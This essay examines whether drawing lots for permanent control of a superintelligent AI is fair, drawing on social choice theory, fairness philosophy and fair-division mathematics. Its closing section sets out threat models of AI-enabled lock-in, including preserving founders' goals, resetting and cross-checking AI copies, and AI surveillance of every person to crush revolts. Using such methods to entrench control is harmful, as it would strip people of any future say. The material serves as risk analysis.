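# One irreversible draw or repeated lotteries for control of powerful AI

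## Drawing lots for control of a powerful AI, and the case from equal chances

People have long used lotteries to decide who gets something when there isn't enough for everyone who wants it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, mention school places, medical school seats and Covid-19 treatments among the goods that institutions have allocated by lottery. The usual defence is that everyone had the same chance. It is less clear how strong that defence is when the prize is lasting control of an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, with no second draw.

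Suppose that ten claimants, A to J, disagree about what a single superintelligent AI should serve. A wants it to raise living standards as fast as possible, B puts the welfare of animals first, C wants it to uphold a religious law, and the other seven have aims of their own. None has a stronger claim to decide than the others, and talks have failed. Someone then proposes drawing one of the ten names at random. The winner would permanently decide what the AI serves, and the other nine would have no say.

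A claimant is a person or group with a claim to a share in deciding what a powerful AI serves, and a control draw is a lottery for the power to decide this. Ex ante fairness depends on the chances each person has before the draw, and ex post fairness depends on what each person gets after it. The ten-way draw is about as fair as possible ex ante, since every claimant has 1 chance in 10, but about as unfair as possible ex post, since one claimant gets all the control. The equal-chances defence is the argument that a lottery treats equal claimants fairly because each had the same chance of winning, and it rests entirely on the ex ante standard. The choice of standard matters a great deal with one draw, but less when people hold many small lotteries among themselves, because the results then tend to even out.

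The example is artificial, but some people who study AI take its concentration of control seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Luisa Rodriguez, has described a future in which one to five companies run a million copies of each of their few smartest AIs. A handful of minds would then decide almost everything, and somebody would have to choose their values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason why that choice might last. Institutions today depend on people whose goals often differ from those of whoever gives the orders, whereas advanced AI could do every task an institution needs to survive. This could lead to lock-in, where some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely ever to change.

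### Random dictatorship, and whether anyone has proposed it

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. In this field, the rule behind the ten-way draw is called random dictatorship, because one participant is picked by lot and that participant's preference becomes the decision. The rule gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. If A reports a false preference and someone else is drawn, A's report changes nothing. If A is drawn, the AI does what A reported, so the lie can only make the outcome worse for A.

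In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, when people rank three or more options without ties, random dictatorship is the only rule that treats all participants alike, never rewards anyone for misreporting their ranking, and never selects an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it. The proof assumes that participants may rank the options in any order.

That assumption matters for AI. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) models each person's preferences about an AI's behaviour as a weighted sum of fixed features, which excludes many possible preferences. In this model, random dictatorship still gives nobody a reason to lie and still delivers what everyone wants when all of them agree, but rules that put each decision the AI will face to a separate vote do both as well. Claimants who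 want people to report their preferences honestly therefore have alternatives to drawing lots, at least if those preferences have this simple form.

Nobody appears to have actually proposed drawing lots for control of a powerful AI. In writing on AI, random dictatorship serves as a thought experiment and as a benchmark for other rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues use it in the same way, and they show that one fixed model can match its average effects, exactly or as closely as one likes, so a developer could get the lottery's expected results without holding it.

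The closest thing to a proposal involves a lottery that the participants only imagine. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) asked how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. He pictured a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain as if an action's chance of adoption equalled its share of the votes, which keeps a bare majority from having absolute power. But the parliament always takes the action with the most votes, and Bostrom counts it as an advantage that this avoids the drawbacks of choosing at random. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord (2021), develops the idea in detail, with a voting rule that makes each option's chance proportional to its votes. Both papers are about moral theories within one person's deliberation, not control of an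 AI.

Bostrom's device later became part of a plan for what a superintelligence should do. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then agree. One version settles the remaining disagreements with a parliament like Bostrom's, whose delegates represent individual people. Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found a serious flaw in this version. If a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible, the other delegates, who must act as if the vote were a lottery, have to treat the fanatics' few votes as a small but real chance of the worst outcome the AI can devise. To remove that chance, they will vote for a lesser punishment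 of themselves.

Yudkowsky accepted the point in 2023, in a note on the Arbital page, and rejected random dictatorship as a starting point for negotiation. In his example, a good outcome is worth +1 to an ordinary person, a hell designed by fanatics is worth −100, an empty future is worth 0, and fanatics make up 1% of the population. A random dictator then offers the ordinary person at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty future. She would rather give the fanatics every resource, provided they did no harm with it.

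With only ten candidates in the draw, the threshold is much lower. If J is the fanatic and each of the other eight rivals would treat A as well as A could wish, A's prospect from the draw is 0.9 − 0.1 × *h*, where *h* is the harm J would do. It turns negative once *h* exceeds 9. If the other eight would treat A less well than that, the threshold falls further.

This objection would also apply to a draw for a single year of control if the winner could do enough damage in that time. Leaving J out of the draw would answer the objection, but only by denying that J's claim equals the others'. Cederborg suggests a different fix for the parliament, which is to ignore a preference about another person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of counting it. A control draw could similarly limit what the winner may do to the nine losers, but the winner would then have less than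 full control.

### Why an equal chance might be fair

The modern debate about fair lotteries owes much to an example that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. He was objecting to John Harsanyi's 1955 derivation of utilitarianism from assumptions about rational choice. Harsanyi assumed that individuals maximise expected utility, that social welfare rises with their expected utilities, and that society's own choices also obey the axioms of expected utility. Diamond challenged the third assumption. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) restates his example with two patients who need the same kidney, would benefit equally from it and have waited equally long.

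| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Person 1 gets the kidney | Person 2 gets the kidney |
| Decide for Person 1 outright | Person 1 gets the kidney | Person 1 gets the kidney |

Suppose the outcome has the same social value, *u*, whether Person 1 or Person 2 gets the kidney. On Harsanyi's assumptions, the coin toss is then worth ½*u* + ½*u* = *u*, the same as giving the kidney to Person 1 outright. Most people, however, think the toss is better, because it gives Person 2 what Diamond called a fair shake. The same arithmetic applies to ten claimants. If the outcome is worth *u* whichever of them controls the AI, a draw is worth 10 × *u*/10 = *u*, and so is appointing A without one.

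A common reply on Harsanyi's behalf is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that getting the kidney through a fair procedure is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism, and possibly a better one. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but think it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. They also show that the judgement in favour of the coin cannot follow from any theory that first scores each outcome without regard to its chance and only then combines the scores. Anyone who thinks the drum fairer than appointing A must hold that chances matter morally in their own right.

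John Broome asked why equal chances should count in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) and gave his fullest answer in "Fairness" (1990). Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these claims. If J would direct the AI more wisely than the other nine, that is a reason to choose J, but not necessarily a duty owed to J. Broome holds that fairness concerns only claims and requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal satisfaction. When two people have equal claims to a single good, a lottery cannot satisfy both claims equally, but it can give each person an equal chance, which Broome describes as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

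Broome's account supports lotteries less strongly than people often suppose. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that a lottery is always second best on this view, because it satisfies one claim and not the other. Giving the good to nobody would be perfectly fair. A doctor with one kidney should still use it, since the benefit outweighs the unfairness, but between rivals the unfairness can outweigh the benefit. Piller gives the example of two competing states that would rather see a prestigious project go to neither of them than toss a coin for it. Claimants to a superintelligent AI could well feel the same, and on Broome's theory they would be right that this is fairer, even if much benefit were lost.

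Other philosophers doubt that a chance can stand in for a good at all. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, compares a chance to a can opener. Suppose several hungry people want the only can of food, and someone gives each of them an opener before deciding who gets the can. Under that procedure, everyone has reason to take an opener, but it would be a mean joke to tell those who get no food that the opener was their share. Henning also argues that a person who has lost a fair toss would gladly have it annulled in exchange for a new chance, however small, even though annulment means that she never really had her 50% chance. The nine losers of a draw for control of the AI would surely take that trade, yet they ought to hesitate if having had a fair chance were itself a substantial benefit.

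Hugh Lazenby (2014) accepts that lotteries may add some fairness but ranks it strictly below fairness in outcomes, so no gain in equal chances could make up for any loss in equal results. On that view, the ten should try every way of making the outcome itself fairer before they draw lots.

Other reasons for using lots do not depend on treating a chance as a portion of the good. In *Good Reasons for Losers*, Spiekermann describes how a lottery keeps improper motives out of a decision, because nobody can predict or steer the result, and expresses impartiality towards the people concerned. He adds that a lottery lets one truthfully tell the loser that she could easily have won. This is true of a coin toss, since the slightest change in the throw would have reversed it. Spiekermann argues that it is not true if the decision is made by looking up random numbers that the two candidates received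 decades earlier as university applicants, when a different number would have sent the loser to a different university and into a different life.

A lottery keeps improper motives out only if nobody can rig the draw, and the temptation to rig it grows with the prize. In *Taming Chance*, Elster recalls that Darius and his competitors agreed to give the Persian empire to the man whose horse neighed first at a given place on a given day. Darius won by arranging beforehand for his horse to meet a mare there.

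### When lots are appropriate

Philosophers broadly agree on two conditions for using a lottery: scarcity and practical indivisibility. As Spiekermann states them, a good is scarce when there are more claims to it than units of it, and practically indivisible when nobody can divide it or when dividing it would have side effects so bad that nobody should. A kidney is practically indivisible because, although it can be physically divided, half a kidney is no use to either patient.

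Scarcity holds in the ten-way case, since there is one AI and ten claims to it. Indivisibility is less certain. An AI that served ten aims at once might serve all of them badly, or joint control might collapse into fighting over the controls, but these are guesses about technology and politics and don't follow from the idea of control. The Arbital page illustrates the right order of steps with an example in which two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You first look for a kind they both like, then for one that the first person likes and the second can tolerate. You flip a coin over who gets their way only after these steps.

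Some writers hold that a lottery is only a tie-breaker, so the claims must be exactly equal. Broome, however, argues that if equal claims call for equal chances, it would be odd for a slightly weaker claim to get no chance at all, so he allows lotteries in which chances vary with the strength of the claims. Jain and colleagues build on this in proposing weighted lotteries for jobs and medical treatment, where algorithms estimate the strength of claims and often get it wrong. On Broome's view, a draw for control of the AI could still be justified if the ten claimants' claims turned out to be slightly unequal, with the names of those with stronger claims entered more than once.

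The other condition, which Spiekermann calls the primacy of fairness, is that respecting claims must outweigh the other moral reasons. It easily does when two similar patients need the same kidney. Control of a superintelligent AI is different, because the winner's choices affect everyone. If nine of the claimants would run the AI tolerably and J would run it disastrously, the difference in results could outweigh any concern for giving J a chance to win.

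### The equal-chances defence of a control draw

With these conditions in place, the defence of the ten-way draw runs like this:

1. The ten claims to decide what the AI serves are equal.
2. The ten cannot share control, or leave it with nobody, without great loss.
3. When it is impossible to satisfy equal claims equally, or too costly, giving each claimant an equal chance is the best available way to honour them.
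4. So the draw is fair, and it does not wrong the nine who lose.

Broome's theory is the reason premise 2 has a clause about leaving control with nobody. If the ten could shelve the AI without losing much, then on his theory they should do that instead of drawing lots.

The wording of the defence doesn't specify how long the winner keeps control, so it applies equally to a draw for one afternoon and a draw for all time. Permanence mostly leaves premise 1 intact, since ten equal claims to a short period of control may well be ten equal claims to a long one. But permanence also makes the list of claimants look incomplete, because people who are not yet born will live under the winner's choice and are not included in the draw.

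Premise 2 is easier to challenge. Control might be hard to divide among ten people at any one moment but easy to divide over time, with each person holding it for a term. A permanent prize rules this out, but whoever designed the draw may have chosen to make it permanent, in which case they made the good indivisible themselves. If instead the technology makes the first winner impossible to remove, the premise holds.

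Permanence matters to the phrase "best available" in premise 3, because a series of draws might honour the same claims better than one. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), a welfare economics paper, defends random dictatorship because it gives everyone a chance, and then discusses repeating it so that every participant eventually gets to choose. The second point doesn't apply to a draw that happens only once. How Broome's theory handles time is also disputed. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, reports Gerard Vong's argument that Broome's account, which treats a lottery as happening at a single moment, gives unfair results in cases that stretch over a longer period.

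The remaining step is from a fair draw to the claim that it wrongs none of the losers. Spiekermann finds a purely ex ante justification unsatisfactory even for ordinary lotteries, because respect for a loser includes having something to say to her afterwards, when she must live with the result. Being fair and wronging no one are nearly the same thing in a coin toss over a theatre ticket, but here the nine losers would have to live with the result for as long as the AI goes on serving the winner.

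## Why many small lotteries tend toward equal shares

If ten claimants repeated a lottery for control every year, with all ten names in each draw, the nine losers of any one draw would have less to complain about. After enough draws, each claimant would probably have won close to a tenth of them, so equal chances would have led to roughly equal results. How fast this happens, and when it fails to happen, can be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic.

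### From equal chances to equal shares

Suppose that *n* claimants hold *T* draws for prizes of the same size, that each claimant has the same chance in every draw, and that no draw influences another. Score a draw as 1 for A if A wins it and 0 otherwise. A wins with probability 1/*n*, so the mean score is 1/*n*. The variance, which measures spread, is the average squared distance from that mean:

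(1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)² + (1 − 1/*n*)(1/*n*)² = (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)

A's share of the prizes is the sum of *T* such scores, divided by *T*. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum has *T* times the variance of one score. Dividing a quantity by *T* divides its variance by *T*², which leaves:

variance of A's share = (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)/*T*

As the number of draws *T* grows, each claimant's mean share stays at 1/*n* and the spread around it shrinks. With ten claimants, the standard deviation is 0.3 for a single draw and 0.3/√*T* for *T* draws. Claimant A's chance of never winning is (1 − 1/*n*)^*T*, which is 0.9^*T* with ten claimants.

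| Draws (ten claimants) | Standard deviation of A's share | Standard deviation of A's number of wins | Chance that A never wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 30 | practically zero |

Ten draws among ten people are very unlikely to produce equal shares. The chance that everyone wins exactly once is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800, whereas rotation would make it certain. Even after 100 draws, the range is wide, with each person having a 97% chance of winning between 4 and 16 times. Halving the spread in people's shares of the wins takes four times as many draws.

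A's share tends toward 10% because early losses become a smaller part of the total, not because later draws make up for them. Suppose A loses the first ten draws. In a series of 100, A can expect to win 9 of the remaining 90 and finish with 9%. In a series of 10,000, A can expect to win 999 of the remaining 9,990 and finish with 9.99%.

### Shares and absolute gaps

As the table shows, A's share gets closer to a tenth while A's number of wins tends to drift further from an equal count. Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*, with food banks in mind, which must hand out donations as they arrive. They measure envy, which is how much more a person values what someone else has received than what she has received. If each item goes to one of *n* people at random and everyone values every item equally, the gap between A's wins and B's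 follows a random walk. Each draw raises the gap by one with probability 1/*n*, lowers it by one with the same probability, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The variance per draw is 2/*n*, so with ten claimants the gap has a standard deviation of about 4.5 wins after 100 draws and 45 after 10,000.

Benade and colleagues prove that the largest envy in the group grows roughly as √(*T*/*n*), so envy per item goes to zero. They also prove that no rule can do much better than this blind lottery if an adversary sets each item's value after seeing who got the earlier ones.

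Whether the growing gap matters depends partly on whether more draws mean more prizes. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused but offered to take 100 such bets, because the law of averages would make him almost sure to come out ahead. Samuelson considered this a fallacy. A hundred bets make an overall loss unlikely, but they also raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. The colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would have divided the original risk instead of adding to it.

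A series of control draws can either divide a fixed period of control or extend it. Suppose the ten claimants have one century of control to allot. A single draw gives one of them all 100 years. A hundred draws for a year each give every claimant 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and 1,200 draws for a month each reduce the standard deviation to about 10 months. Because the total is fixed, the gap in years shrinks along with the spread in shares. If the draws instead continue beyond the first century, the shares still converge but the gap in years widens.

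In an open-ended series, equality can be judged by each claimant's share of the total or by the gaps between claimants' totals. Shares seem the better measure if each claimant is owed an equal part of the whole, or if further wins matter less to someone who has already had many. A claimant who has held power for 970 years out of 10,000 has little reason to envy one who has held it for 1,030. Gaps are the better measure if every unit matters as much as the one before. If two towns draw lots for donor kidneys, a shortfall of 30 kidneys means 30 patients without one, however many others have had transplants. Shares seem to suit control of an AI better, although people who live during the years their side missed out on might disagree.

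### Unequal stakes and the effective number of draws

Prizes are seldom all the same size. Let *w* stand for the stakes of a draw, and let A's share be the stakes A wins divided by the stakes of all the draws. The same derivation then gives:

variance of A's share = (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*) × Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)²

The last factor replaces 1/*T*. Its inverse, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is the effective number of draws, which is the number of equal-stakes lotteries that would even out results as much as the unequal ones do. When all stakes are equal, it is *T*.

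If one draw carries 99% of the stakes and a thousand equal draws share the remaining 1%, then with total stakes of 1, the sum of squared stakes is 0.99² + 1,000 × 0.00001², or about 0.9801. The effective number of draws is 1/0.9801 ≈ 1.02, so these 1,001 lotteries equalize shares hardly more than a single lottery would. In general, if the largest draw carries a fraction *s* of the stakes, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*s*², no matter how many draws share the rest. This limit is 4 if the largest draw carries half the stakes and 100 if it carries a tenth.

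Timing can have the same effect. If each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before, the weights are 1, δ, δ², .... The weights sum to 1/(1 − δ) and their squares to 1/(1 − δ²), so an endless series has an effective number of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.95 this is 39, so A's weighted share still has a standard deviation of about 0.048 after infinitely many draws. Claimants might discount in this way because they are impatient, or because early holders of control make decisions that later holders must accept.

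Shares also stay unequal if each prize is twice as large as the last. The effective number of draws never reaches 3, and the latest winner always holds more than half of everything awarded so far. Yearly draws for control of an AI whose power doubled every year would fit this pattern.

### Envy-freeness up to one good

Fair division researchers have looked for lotteries that are fair both before the draw (ex ante) and after it (ex post). Their central test is envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another person's bundle of goods to her own. Freeman, Shah and Vaish note in *Best of Both Worlds* (2020) that a single draw for everything passes this test ex ante but fails it ex post.

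Lotteries that give people the same chances can have very different results. Aziz (2020), in *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, gives an example with two people who both like item *a* best, then *b*, then *c*. A coin toss could decide who gets all three items, or it could decide who gets *a* and who gets *b* and *c*. Each person has a 50% chance of getting each item either way, but in the second lottery both people always get something.

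Since exact envy-freeness ex post is often impossible, theorists use a weaker test. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if any person's envy of another would disappear once a single suitably chosen good left the other's bundle. Freeman and colleagues proved that a lottery can always combine this property ex post with exact envy-freeness ex ante, provided that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. (This is doubtful for terms of control, because one holder can undo what another has done.)

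Aziz found a simpler way to construct such a lottery. His method treats the goods as food. Everyone eats at the same speed, always choosing their favourite among what is left, and the fraction of a good that a person eats becomes her probability of getting it. The method then cuts each person's meal into stretches just long enough to eat one whole good, and draws lots so that she gets one good from each stretch, except perhaps the last if the goods run out. Nobody prefers a good from a later stretch to the one she got from an earlier stretch, so nobody falls behind by more than one good.

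When 100 one-year terms of control are divided among ten claimants who all value them equally, the test allows no two claimants to differ by more than one term, so each must get exactly ten. Independent draws would produce this result about once in 42 million series.

With only one good, however, every allocation passes the test. If A wins permanent control of the AI, removing the AI from A's bundle leaves nothing for the other nine to envy. The permanent draw therefore passes, but so does handing the AI to A without a draw. Aziz, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Best of Both Worlds*, acknowledge that their ex post tests are vacuous when each person gets exactly one good. The test is also weak when one good is worth far more than the others. If one prize carries 99% of the stakes, an allocation can pass even if one claimant gets that prize and a tenth of all the small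 prizes.

### Draws with an unknown future

These lotteries require a full list of the goods at the start, but people who draw lots year after year may not know how many draws there will be or what each will be worth. The survey *Online Fair Division* (2019) points out that when two people want the next item, nobody can allocate it fairly without knowing whether later items will compensate the one who misses out.

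Chen and Long (2026), in *Randomized Online Fair Division*, examined how far randomness can help when each good must be given to someone as soon as it arrives and only the number of people, *n*, is known in advance. No method can guarantee even a small degree of fairness in every possible outcome, so they studied how fair the outcome is on average for the least favourable series of goods. One of their tests, proportionality up to one good, adds a person's value for the best good she missed to her value for what she received, and compares the sum with 1/*n* of her value for all the goods. The allocation's score is the lowest fraction of that target that anyone reaches, capped at 1.

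If an independent draw with equal chances decides who gets each good, the average score in the worst series is close to 1/log *n* for large groups, or roughly 0.07 for a million people. In a group that large, somebody will almost certainly win nothing she values, even if everyone could expect several wins.

Chen and Long's own method links the draws. Goods pass along a fixed line of people, and chance decides which goods each person considers. Each person sorts these into batches of similar value and keeps the good at a random position in each full batch. A final draw with equal chances assigns any good that nobody keeps. Every good still goes to each person with probability 1/*n*, but for large groups the average score stays at or above about 0.38. We can infer little from this about ten claimants, for whom 1/log *n* would be 0.43 anyway. But the method shows that equal chances do not require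 independent draws, and that linked draws can even out results better than independent ones.

The results for envy are much worse. Chen and Long prove that no method can guarantee even a rough approximation to envy-freeness up to one good with a probability above (*n* + 1)/2*n*, which is 55% for ten people. A stricter test, envy-freeness up to any good, requires envy to disappear whichever good is removed, and no method can guarantee any positive probability of passing it. The proof uses a series of goods that may stop at any time, with each good worth far more than all the earlier ones together. Whoever gets the latest good is so far ahead that the allocation fails, unless that person had nothing before. This exception can occur only once per person, so with ten people and 1,000 possible stopping points, the allocation passes at no more than ten of them. Repeated draws for an AI that keeps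 getting much more powerful would be closer to this worst case than to a food bank.

The value of the goods can also depend on chance. In *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Igarashi and Oh (2026) give an example in which two fishers must divide three fishing grounds. Tina wants only tuna, and Sam wants only salmon. Two of the grounds are well known and yield 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored and, for each species separately, has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons and otherwise holds none.

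If Tina gets both known grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, each can expect 10 tons, so the division is fair ex ante. But Sam will envy Tina unless his ground has salmon, and Tina will envy Sam if it has tuna, so the probability that neither envies the other is only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If each instead gets one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina has reason to envy him beforehand, but the probability that neither envies the other afterward is 0.99.

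This example shows how hard it is to know whether stakes are comparable. A year in control of an AI might be uneventful, or it might decide everything that comes after. The example is not an argument against drawing lots, though, because no lottery decides who gets what in it.

Igarashi and Oh find that, for two people, dividing goods fairly ex ante also gives the best chance of fairness ex post if each good's value is a sum of independent draws from one common distribution. The same holds for larger groups under some further conditions. But if such values vary continuously, no division among *n* people has more than a 1/*n*^*n* chance of being envy-free, which is one in ten billion for ten people. For groups of that size, it makes more sense to ask how close the results come to equality than whether they are exactly equal.

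### What averaging depends on

Besides comparable stakes, averaging depends on independent draws, the same claimants throughout and enough time.

Repeated draws even out shares less well when their results are positively correlated, which can happen even if everyone has an equal chance in each draw. Suppose the drum has a flaw that favours one of the ten names, and each name is equally likely to be the favoured one. Before the series begins, everyone has 1 chance in 10 in every draw, but the favoured name will keep winning too often. If A's results in any two draws have correlation ρ, then *T* draws even out A's share as well as *T*/(1 + (*T* − 1)ρ) independent draws would, and this number cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. A flaw that lets the favoured name win 38% of the time makes ρ about 0.1, so endless draws would even out shares no better than about ten independent ones. At ρ = 1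 the same claimant wins every time, so the series amounts to a single draw. A winner who fixed the next draw would create positive correlation on purpose. Negative correlation makes shares more equal than independent draws would.

The claimants have to stay the same because the variance formula describes one person's share over many draws. If 10,000 groups of ten strangers each hold one draw, a tenth of the participants win, but each participant still gets all or nothing. Draws that continue for centuries would partly resemble this case, because each person would live through only some of them. Someone who takes part in 50 yearly draws with ten claimants has a 0.5% chance of never winning, but someone who dies after five has a 59% chance. If the claimants are states or religious communities, their shares could even out over a millennium while their members' shares do not.

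Shares take more draws to become nearly equal when there are more claimants. With *n* claimants and *T* draws, the standard deviation of each claimant's share is √((*n* − 1)/*T*) times the expected share. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the expected share takes 900 draws with ten claimants, and about 800 billion if 8 billion people each have a claim. Claimants may also wait a long time for their first win. With ten claimants, A has a 12% chance of losing the first 20 draws, which would take two centuries if each term lasted a decade.

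Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, propose a measure that accounts for such waiting. They add up the largest envy in the group after each good, so envy counts for more the longer it lasts. Their model has no lotteries, and the values of all the goods are known from the start. In one example, two people receive many small goods worth 99 in total, then one good worth 100. Giving all the small goods to one person and the large one to the other leaves a final gap of only 1, but the person waiting for the large good falls further behind at every step. With 100 small goods, the envy adds up to about 5,000. If the two take turns instead, they stay almost level until the large good opens a gap of 100, and the total is about 150.

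Taking turns does so well partly because the series ends as soon as the large good arrives. If the count continued and nobody received anything more, the gap of 100 would add another 100 to the total in every later period, and taking turns would become the worse choice within 50 periods.

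## How a permanent draw for AI control differs from other irreversible lotteries

Results can only even out if there are more draws, and a draw for permanent control of an AI rules them out. The obvious complaint is that such a draw is irreversible. But so are many lotteries that hardly anyone objects to. "Irreversible" runs together at least four properties:

- Finality: nobody can undo the result.
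- Duration: the benefit lasts a long time, perhaps without end.
- Scope: the prize covers nearly everything people care about.
- Control of the next draw: the winner decides whether there is ever another one.

### Kidneys, conscripts and doges

If the two patients who need the same kidney toss a coin for it, and the loser will die before another becomes available, the result is as final as it could be. Yet most people think the toss is fair, so finality alone cannot be what is wrong with a control draw. Finality also doesn't distinguish a permanent draw from repeated ones. If the ten claimants drew lots every year, each draw would still have an irreversible result, because nobody could later give B the year that A had already used.

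A kidney can benefit its recipient for decades, but the benefit ends when she dies, if not sooner. The draw affects nearly everything the two patients want, since they have to be alive to enjoy most of it. It affects other people very little, because the winner gains no power over them and has no say in who gets the next kidney.

A military draft lottery assigns a burden instead of a benefit. On 1 December 1969, the US Selective Service drew the 366 possible birthdays to set the order in which it would call up men born between 1944 and 1950. It eventually called men with the first 195 dates drawn. Conscripts normally served for two years, so the burden was temporary for most but final for those who died. More draws followed for younger men until conscription ended in 1973, but each covered a different group, so they didn't even out the burden among the men in the first draw. A man's result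 in one draw gave him no power over the next.

The office of doge, the head of the Venetian republic, is a closer comparison, because the prize was political power for life. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) describes the procedure Venice used from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. Venice first drew lots to pick 30 members of the Great Council, an assembly of male oligarchs that grew from 480 members to more than 2,000, and then drew lots again to reduce the 30 to nine. The nine elected a group of 40, lots reduced the 40 to 12, and elections and lots kept alternating until a group of 41 chose the doge with at least 25 votes.

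Lots picked the electors, not the doge himself, and a faction's chances depended on how many electors had to agree. Molinari models a simpler procedure with two factions, in which lots pick a single committee, which chooses the winner. If neither faction has enough votes, they negotiate, and each gets its way with a probability equal to its share of the committee. In this model, a faction with 30% of a large council would win about 10% of the time if nine electors decided by simple majority, and about 22% of the time if seven of the nine had to agree. Its chance is at most 30%, which it reaches if the committee must be unanimous or has only one member (random dictatorship).

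A doge's term had no fixed end, but he had less power than someone who wins control of a superintelligent AI. He governed one state alongside powerful councils, and an oath limited his powers, which left much of what Venetians cared about outside his control. He also couldn't name his successor. When the doge Marino Faliero plotted in 1355 to make himself lord of the city, the Council of Ten had him beheaded. About 75 doges took office under the procedure in 529 years, or one every seven years on average, so a faction that lost one election could expect its members to see several more.

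| | Can anyone undo the result? | How long does it last? | What does it cover? | Does the winner control the next draw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney lottery | Not once the loser has died | At most the recipient's lifetime | Nearly everything for two patients, very little for others | No |
| Draft lottery | Not for those who die | Usually two years | The freedom and safety of those it selects | No |
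| Election of a doge | Sometimes, since Venice could depose a doge | The doge's lifetime | Part of the government of one state | No |
| Permanent control draw | No | Possibly without end | Nearly everything, for everyone | Yes, if the AI obeys the winner |

Only the control draw combines all four properties. That alone doesn't make it less fair than the others, but any difference in fairness would probably come from these properties. In a control draw, duration is closely connected to control of the next draw. A doge's rule ended when he died, and other people then ran the next election. The winner of a control draw would command the system that would enforce any rule requiring another draw.

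The scope of the prize depends on how powerful the AI is and how few limits the ten claimants place on its use. It is harder to say whether the winner could keep control indefinitely, because that depends on what future technology makes possible.

### Why control of advanced AI might last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that the outcome of such a draw could last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, a lower bar than superintelligence. They argue that an institution with such AI could preserve a detailed specification of its goals, pursue them competently and prevent others from disrupting it. If it began with enough power, they argue, it could continue for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

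Preserving the founders' goals looks like the easiest part. Written records leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about technologies they never imagined. An institution could instead store an AI that had discussed unusual cases with the founders at length, and consult it when a new case came up. It might even be able to store working copies of the founders' minds.

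Keeping several copies protects this information against random errors. Suppose each copy of a digit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong when someone checks it. The majority of three copies is then wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million checks. This only works if the errors are independent, so the institution would need to keep its copies far apart, because a meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside.

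Carrying out the goals is harder. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones. But nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem). Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in would require solving only an easier version of this problem, because AI at roughly human level would be enough and small errors in its goals might be tolerable. An institution with no serious rivals could also use slow and expensive safety methods, because it could stop anyone from using a faster but less reliable system.

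An AI that starts out loyal might change as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could keep the original system and start a fresh copy for each important decision. It could give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their answers. It could also reset working systems often, and have copies with less experience supervise those that need more. If some argument kept changing the AI's goals, a cautious enough institution could keep its systems away from that argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical and technological progress.

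The remaining danger is disruption, so Finnveden and colleagues look at what has made states unstable in the past. Ageing and death force every regime to find new leaders, who may have different aims. They cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Either way, AI systems don't age, and an institution could replace any that it lost.

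Foreign powers have ended many regimes, including the Venetian republic, which fell to Napoleon, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. A world government, or a state far stronger than all others combined, would not face this danger. Internal revolts often succeed because soldiers or officials join them or stand aside, which loyal AI systems would not do. Without such help, an uprising would face an overwhelmingly stronger opponent that could assign an AI to watch each person on Earth.

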